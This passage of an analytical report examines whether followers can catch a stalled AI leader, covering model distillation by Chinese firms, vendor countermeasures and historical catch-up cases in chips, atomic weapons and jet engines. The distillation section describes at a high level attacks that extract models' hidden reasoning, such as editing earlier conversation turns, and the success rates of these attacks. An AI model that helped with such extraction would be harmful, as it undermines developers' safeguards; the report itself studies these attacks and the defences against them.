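If Alibaba's exchanges averaged only 1,000 tokens each, they would total 151 billion tokens, nearly 40 times what DeepSeek needed to distil R1 into Qwen. But developers also used Claude to grade answers and clean up data, so the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the exchanges improved their models.

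The NSA, CISA and FBI made a stronger claim in a joint cybersecurity advisory from September 2026, calling distillation the "core" of six Chinese companies' development strategy. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns. The advisory also appears to contain an error. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, seven months before GPT-5.

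*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a Chinese expert who used to head a research institute at the AI company SenseTime. He responded to an earlier accusation against Alibaba by saying that distillation is common throughout the industry. Tian is right that developers routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic's complaint is about fraudulent access and copying without permission. Anthropic is also a competitor, so it is not a neutral accuser.

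Outsiders have little way to check who is responsible for a distillation campaign. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt, first observed in early July, to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. OpenAI linked part of the activity to Moonshot but gave no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

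### Countermeasures

At first, Anthropic mainly tried to find and ban the accounts involved. It built systems to detect suspicious patterns, shared information with other companies and checked some customers' identities more carefully. But when it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

Newer safeguards make a model's outputs less useful for training. Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation. Attackers had used such edits to make the model reveal its reasoning.

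OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes a similar combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. In OpenAI's own tests, attacks designed to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). OpenAI also trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that learned from exact reasoning outperformed those that learned from summaries. Hiding the reasoning should therefore make copying less effective, but followers can still learn from the answers and code that the leader sells.

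These protections also have downsides for legitimate users. O'Shei argues that customers need to see a model's reasoning to notice when an automated process is going wrong. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use, and that their efforts against misuse have had mixed success.

Followers can also switch to copying a less protected model. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model. One leader's safeguards therefore do little to slow followers if a competitor sells a model that is nearly as good but less protected.

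A leader can avoid the problem by keeping its best model private. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. But this also limits how much the leader can earn from the model.

### Shared and private data

Most of the text that developers use for pretraining is public, so leaders and followers can collect much the same material. If the leader's progress slowed because its models had learned nearly all they could from this text, a follower with enough compute could reach the same limit and close the gap.

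Leaders also have data that followers can't easily collect. Records of how customers use a model show what people want it to do and where it fails. A company whose customers give its models difficult work gets more useful records. Followers that release open-weight models lose some of this information because they don't see what happens when people run the models on their own computers.

Anthropic says some Chinese developers have obtained transcripts from American models. SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect customers' exchanges with them. DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the responses for training.

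Training environments are another kind of private data. They are collections of tasks, often with automatic checks, in which a model learns by trial and error through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks distillation can't fully replace this process, so followers will probably still have to build environments and run the training themselves. The leader's models can help build them. Alibaba used Claude to develop environments, and Z.ai used it to write tasks, solutions and tests, but both companies still needed their own compute for the training.

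If the leader plateaued because it ran out of private data, the result would depend on whether followers could get similar data. Suppose the leader had exhausted both the public text and its own usage records and environments. A follower with only the public text would level off at a lower point, even with as many chips as the leader. It could close the gap by attracting more customers, building its own environments or buying data. If instead everyone found it equally hard to create new tasks that still taught the models something, followers could narrow the gap by working through easier tasks that the leader had already used up.

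### Copying from a leader that has stopped

When the leader stops improving, the follower no longer falls further behind while it trains a copy. A leader that gains 14 points a year on the capability index gains 3.5 points during a three-month training run, but little or nothing once it reaches a plateau.

If the leader has halted or reached a ceiling, new methods also no longer have to favour the follower to close the gap, because the follower can use a more efficient algorithm to catch up while the leader can't use it to move further ahead. But if the leader has slowed because it lacks money or chips, better algorithms still help it, and Epoch AI's test applies as before.

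A follower might not need more chips to catch up. Suppose it has a tenth of the compute that the leader used to train its best model. If the compute needed to train a model of that level falls threefold each year, the follower could reach it in about 25 months. If the compute needed falls 16-fold each year, it would take ten months, and at 60-fold about seven.

The faster times are probably too optimistic for a plateau, because the higher rates come from years when the frontier kept advancing. A developer trying to match GPT-4 in 2025 could learn from models much better than GPT-4. At a plateau, the best teacher is the model the follower is trying to match, and all four of R1's students scored below R1 on every test in the table. As in the diffusion equation, the last part of the gap would take longest to close. The leader could slow followers further by withholding its model, though departing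 staff and published research would still spread its methods.

Copying several leaders could take a follower slightly further than copying one. If one leader had the best model for coding and another had the best for science, a follower that learned from both could have the best model overall without being better than the leaders at either. American agencies say that Chinese companies try to copy the best abilities of each American model.

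To go beyond what its teacher models can do, a follower would need its own discoveries or reinforcement learning on problems those models can't solve. Both take compute, and the leader might still have more. A follower that made a breakthrough could also lose its advantage quickly. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI's o1, and a leader that had merely run out of ideas could copy a follower's published method at least as fast.

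## Catching up in other industries

Leaders in older technologies have stalled for years, which no AI leader has yet done. Some of their followers passed them, while others stayed decades behind. The outcome depended heavily on why the leader slowed and whether the follower could buy or copy what it lacked.

### Intel stalls and TSMC passes it

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing after a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means more transistors fit on a chip. Intel led the industry for many years. From 1999 to 2011, it began producing a new generation every two years, according to *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (Shilov, 2018). The next generation, 14 nm, took three years and arrived in 2014. Intel planned to start 10 nm in the second half of 2016, but it postponed mass production to 2017, then to 2018 and finally to 2019.

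Intel printed circuits using light with a wavelength of 193 nm, much longer than the width of the circuit features. It therefore exposed some layers up to six times, drawing part of the pattern each time. Each extra exposure added cost and another chance of a defect. Intel had also chosen a very dense layout, and too many of its chips came out faulty.

TSMC, then a follower, began mass production of chips with three-dimensional transistors in 2015, nearly four years after Intel introduced them. By TSMC's dates, it reached 7 nm in 2018, 5 nm in 2020, 3 nm in 2022 and 2 nm in late 2025. These names aren't comparable across companies, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019* describes them as mostly marketing. Analysts quoted by Electronic Design expected TSMC's 7 nm chips to compete closely with Intel's 10 nm chips.

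If those two generations were equivalent, TSMC would have been about two years behind if Intel had kept to its plan. Instead, TSMC was about a year ahead. That three-year swing equals Intel's delay, so TSMC took the lead just by keeping to its own schedule. TSMC did not have Intel's problem. It printed its first 7 nm chips with the same kind of light as Intel but used a slightly less dense layout.

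Intel has taken much longer to recover because TSMC kept improving its own processes. In November 2026, five years into its effort to rival TSMC as a contract manufacturer, Intel announced the first outside customer for its 18A process (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). It has committed to mass-producing its next process, 14A, in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*). It expects 14A to perform within 5 percent of TSMC's A14 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel expects 14A to be 'within 5%' the performance of TSMC's A14*). If both forecasts hold, Intel will be roughly level with TSMC again ten years after TSMC passed it.

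### SMIC chases a moving frontier

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has followed TSMC while facing growing American restrictions. The table lists the year each company began volume production of each chip generation, or the year its chips first appeared in products.

| Generation | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| 16 or 14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
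| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021 to 2023 | 3 to 5 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 2025 | at least 5 years |

SMIC's 7 nm chips appeared in bitcoin-mining machines in 2021 and in a Huawei phone in 2023. The last row is a minimum because SMIC's newest process packs transistors less densely than TSMC's 5 nm. Analysts found that process in a Huawei phone in December 2025. By then TSMC was starting production at 2 nm.

Experienced staff helped SMIC keep up. Liang Mong-song, a former research executive at TSMC, became SMIC's co-chief executive in 2017, and SMIC began 14 nm production two years later. But SMIC could not buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC has used since 2019, because the Dutch government never allowed their only maker, ASML, to ship one to China. SMIC reached 7 nm by exposing layers repeatedly with older machines. TSMC had already shown that this could work, but Intel's experience shows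 how costly it can be. SMIC's production dates understate its disadvantage because they don't reflect how many good chips it gets from each wafer.

If TSMC stopped advancing, that would help SMIC catch up only to the limit of what SMIC's existing machines can print. To go further, SMIC would need new machines from Chinese suppliers, whose progress doesn't depend on TSMC's.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

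The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949. The Soviet Union had a fixed target, because its first bomb only had to match the American design of 1945.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet leadership ordered a close copy. Soviet scientists also had their own design, which was lighter and about twice as powerful, but they did not test it until 1951, two years after the copy. That gap fits the historian David Holloway's estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

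Spies could not supply uranium or plutonium, so the Soviet Union had to find ore, build reactors and extract the plutonium itself. Its first reactor started in December 1946, four years after the first American one, the same lag as for the bomb. Britain's experience also suggests that industry mattered more than designs. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain started its own programme later, spent less on it and did not test a bomb until October 1952.

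In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the next month. But the United States already had well over 100 bombs, and the Soviet stockpile did not surpass the American one until the late 1970s.

### Chinese jet engines

A slow-moving frontier does not guarantee that followers will catch up. China began developing the WS-10 fighter engine in the 1980s. The most similar Russian engine, the AL-31F, entered service in the mid-1980s, but China's newest fighters did not switch from Russian engines to the WS-10 until around 2020, about 35 years later.

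The best American fighter engines changed little for much of that time. The F-22's engine entered service in 2005, and the F-35's was developed from it. China was still bringing its intended equivalent, the WS-15, into service in the mid-2020s. Its C919 airliner began carrying passengers in 2023 with engines from CFM, a joint venture between America's GE and France's Safran.

Turbine blades are one of the hardest parts of a jet engine to reproduce. They spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their own metal, so manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal, with narrow cooling channels inside and a protective coating outside. Competitors can take an engine apart, as China has been able to do with Russian engines since the 1990s, and measure the shape and composition of its blades. But they can't learn from a finished blade how to cast one or avoid defects. Engineers learn this by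 making and testing many blades, and testing how long an engine lasts can take thousands of hours.

Technical difficulty may not fully explain the lag. China could buy Russian engines, which reduced the pressure to make its own, and it didn't create a single state company for aircraft engines until 2016. More money and urgency might have shortened the lag, but we can't tell by how much.

### Two centuries of adoption

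Single cases can support almost any view, so broader evidence is useful. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) studied how 25 major technologies, from textile spindles to the internet, spread through 139 countries. It separated how long a technology takes to arrive from how heavily people use it afterwards. A simple measure of use would mix the two up.

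They assumed that each technology follows the same curve everywhere. A late arrival shifts a country's curve to the right, and less intensive use shifts it down. Leaving out the adjustments for income, the curve is

log of use = country's level + common trend + b ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the date, τ the year of invention, D the adoption lag and b a constant for each technology. The last term rises quickly at first and then flattens. It adds ten times as much to growth five years after a technology arrives as it does 50 years after. Comin and Mestieri can therefore estimate the arrival date from how sharply the curve bends, even if the records begin later. They discarded about a third of the estimates as implausible or imprecise.

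Countries adopted technologies an average of 42 years after their invention, with average lags ranging from 130 years for spindles to six for the internet. For each year later that a technology was invented, the lag was 1.06 percent shorter outside the West and 0.76 percent shorter within it. The table shows the lags that these fitted trends imply for technologies invented in 1820 and 1980.

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Intensity of use elsewhere, relative to the West |
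|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1980 | 11 years | 15 years | 25% |

The difference in arrival dates fell from 42 years to about four, while the difference in intensity of use grew. The trend in intensity is only a rough average, since a technology's year of invention explains just 11 percent of the variation outside the West. According to the blog ChatGDP, for instance, smartphones needed roughly 15 years to spread to half of sub-Saharan Africa.

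When Comin and Mestieri put these trends into a model of economic growth, differences in how technologies spread raised the income gap between the West and other countries 2.9-fold from 1820 to 2000, about three quarters of the actual increase. The slow arrival of technologies explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains it in the twentieth.

These lags measure how long countries took to start using a technology rather than producing it. A country counts as having adopted the telephone once people there use it, even if the country imports every handset. For AI, the results are therefore better evidence of how quickly countries will start using new models than of how quickly they will learn to build them.

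### Record-setting and ordinary components

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) found that ordinary electronic components usually fall further behind the best ones. M'Hamdi and Jeong analysed 1.74 million product records from the catalogues of two large distributors and tracked 204 measures of performance, such as the speed of memory chips. For each measure, they divided the level of the top 5 percent of products by that of the median product and compared the ratio at the start and end of the series. The ratio rose for 179 measures, fell for 24 and stayed the same for one. In the median case it grew 2.36-fold.

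If the frontier for a component doubled every five years, a 2.36-fold widening would mean the typical product's lag had grown by about six years. But M'Hamdi and Jeong compared products rather than companies. The same manufacturer may sell both a record-setting chip and a basic one, because many customers don't need the best and changing a component can mean redesigning a whole device.

Progress at the frontier came in bursts. In a closer analysis of 29 measures, 78 percent of the episodes of large improvement lasted a single year. Ordinary products usually didn't catch up between bursts. Across 494 observations in which the frontier stood still, the median change in the typical product's performance was zero, and in 37 percent of them its performance fell. In the extreme case of programmable logic chips, the typical size of the less advanced chips on sale fell by an average of 36 percent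 a year in the nine years without a frontier advance.

Some of these pauses may come from the method, which records the highest level reached so far and ignores small changes. Even so, the results weaken the assumption that followers automatically close the gap when the leader plateaus. Followers may have little reason to catch up if cheaper, less capable products sell well.

### Windows of opportunity

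Followers often take the lead when the technology or market changes. In *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership*, Lee and Malerba (2017) call such changes "windows of opportunity". A window can open because of a new technology, a change in demand, or a change in government policy and other institutions. The table lists the main changes in leadership in the six industries they reviewed.

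| Industry | Change of leader | Date | Main opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | Motorola to Nokia | 1998 | Digital networks |
| Mobile phones | Nokia to Samsung | 2012 | Smartphones |
| Memory chips | United States to Japan | 1982 | New chip generations |
| Memory chips | Japan to South Korea | 1993 | New generations, investment in downturns |
| Cameras | Germany to Japan | mid-1960s | Single-lens reflex cameras |
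| Regional jets | Fokker to Bombardier | 1995 | Demand for 50-seat jets |
| Regional jets | Bombardier to Embraer | 2005 | Demand for larger jets |
| Steel | United States to Japan | about 1980 | New type of furnace |
| Steel | Japan to South Korea | 1998 | Cheap equipment in a downturn |
| Wine | New producers join France and Italy | mid-1990s | New wine drinkers |

Leaders often respond too slowly, which Lee and Malerba call the "incumbent trap". Motorola kept investing in analogue phones as digital networks spread. Such choices can be reasonable at the time. A new technology is often more expensive and less reliable than the old one at first, and the company that gets the most out of the old one has the least reason to switch.

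The South Korean steelmaker POSCO instead learned with mature technology imported from Japan, then bought advanced equipment cheaply for its second mill during a slump, when established companies were more willing to sell. In most of the other cases, the technology or the market was changing quickly. A plateau therefore helps followers that can buy mature technology, but it removes the sudden changes that have let other followers jump ahead.

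A new technology doesn't always weaken the leader. Digital sensors replaced film in single-lens reflex cameras, but the rest of the camera stayed much the same, and Japanese companies already knew a lot about digital electronics. They kept their lead for more than two decades. Samsung and other South Korean companies have led in memory chips since 1993, through many new generations of chips.

*A history-friendly model of the successive changes in industrial leadership* (Landini, Lee and Malerba, 2017) reproduced several of these patterns in a simulation. Changes of leader depended on factors such as how disruptive a new technology was and how strongly the leader stuck to the old one. Landini, Lee and Malerba built the model to match cases they already knew, so it tests the explanation's consistency more than its ability to predict.

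The dates in the table mostly reflect market share, which can shift without a change in technical ability. In flash memory, for example, Samsung passed Toshiba in sales although Toshiba's technical ability still seemed comparable (Shin, 2015).

### Which followers try harder

When a leader invents a better product, much of the new revenue replaces sales of its old product. A follower with the same invention takes customers from other companies, so it may have more reason to invest.

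But a follower also has to consider what it will earn after catching up. In 2005 the economist Philippe Aghion and four co-authors published a model in which two companies are either level or one step apart. The follower has to draw level before it can take the lead. If the leader's profit is 1 and the interest rate is ignored, the research efforts are

Each level rival: n₀ = √(h² + 2(1 − π₀)) − h

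Follower: n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2) − h − n₀

Here π₀ is the profit each company earns when they are level, and h is how fast a follower catches up by free copying. The table shows three cases.

| Profit when level (π₀) | Free copying (h) | Research by each level rival | Research by a follower | Follower's total speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
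| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In the second row, fierce competition wipes out the profits of rivals that are level. These rivals do more research to get ahead and escape this, but a follower does less because catching up would not by itself earn it a profit. In the third row, copying lets the follower catch up faster even though it does less research. Level rivals also cut their research sharply because neither would keep a lead for long.

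The gap in this model never exceeds one step. In related models with larger gaps, followers that are far behind tend to give up. Suppose each step costs 10 and taking the lead is worth 35, with no reward along the way. A follower that needs three steps to take the lead would gain 5 by continuing, while one that needs four would lose 5.

In 2018, GlobalFoundries was preparing its own 7 nm process, and Electronic Design named it alongside TSMC as a threat to Intel. That August, GlobalFoundries abandoned the process because it did not expect to earn back the investment, and it stopped competing at the frontier. Intel had become easier to catch when its progress stalled, but TSMC was still ahead.

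Hard disks offer a good test of these theories because storage density is easy to measure. The economist Josh Lerner examined data on the industry from 1971 to 1988 and found that companies trailing the leader were the most likely to improve their drives. This supports the idea that followers try harder.

Later evidence is less clear. Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, modelled the hard disk drive industry from 1996 to 2016, when it shrank from about a dozen global companies to three. They found that innovation rises with the number of competitors and then levels off, whereas in Aghion's model it can fall when competition becomes intense. However, the number of companies is only a rough measure of competition, and it doesn't measure how far each company was behind the leader. Companies that left the industry also drop out of the data, so the remaining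 followers may look more determined than followers in general.

### What carries over to AI

AI methods spread more easily than the skills needed to make jet engines. A new employee can bring knowledge of a training method, and a company with enough chips can try it within weeks. A stolen model is also more useful than a stolen bomb design, because the model is a finished product. But if a company offers its model only online, customers can study what the model produces without seeing how the company trained it, just as they can study a turbine blade without seeing how it was made.

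Access to inputs may matter as much as knowledge. TSMC and Intel could buy machines from the same suppliers, and POSCO could buy modern steelmaking equipment. An American AI company trailing a stalled leader has similar access, but export controls limit what a Chinese company can buy, as they do for SMIC. A close American competitor is therefore more likely than a Chinese one to pass a stalled AI leader.

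POSCO's experience also suggests that a slump could help followers. If leading AI companies lost confidence in larger models and cut their orders, chips could become cheaper for everyone allowed to buy them.

Timescales in chipmaking and AI are very different. Intel's three-year delay turned an expected two-year lead into a one-year deficit. In the same proportions, an AI developer with a six-month lead would be three months behind after a nine-month stall. A follower that relied heavily on copying would need longer to catch up.

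Unlike AI models, these older products could not do much of the research for their own successors, so the historical cases provide little evidence about whether AI could let a leader pull away.

Cases from other industries also make catching up look easier than it is, because people remember the followers that succeeded. Lee and Malerba chose industries where leadership had changed, so their 11 changes of leader don't show how often followers succeed. They note that several latecomer countries stalled partway, citing Ireland's software industry as an example. TSMC's rise is much better known than GlobalFoundries' retreat, although both companies were chasing Intel at the same time. A fair estimate of a follower's chances would count every company that started behind, including those that merged, closed or settled for a cheaper product.
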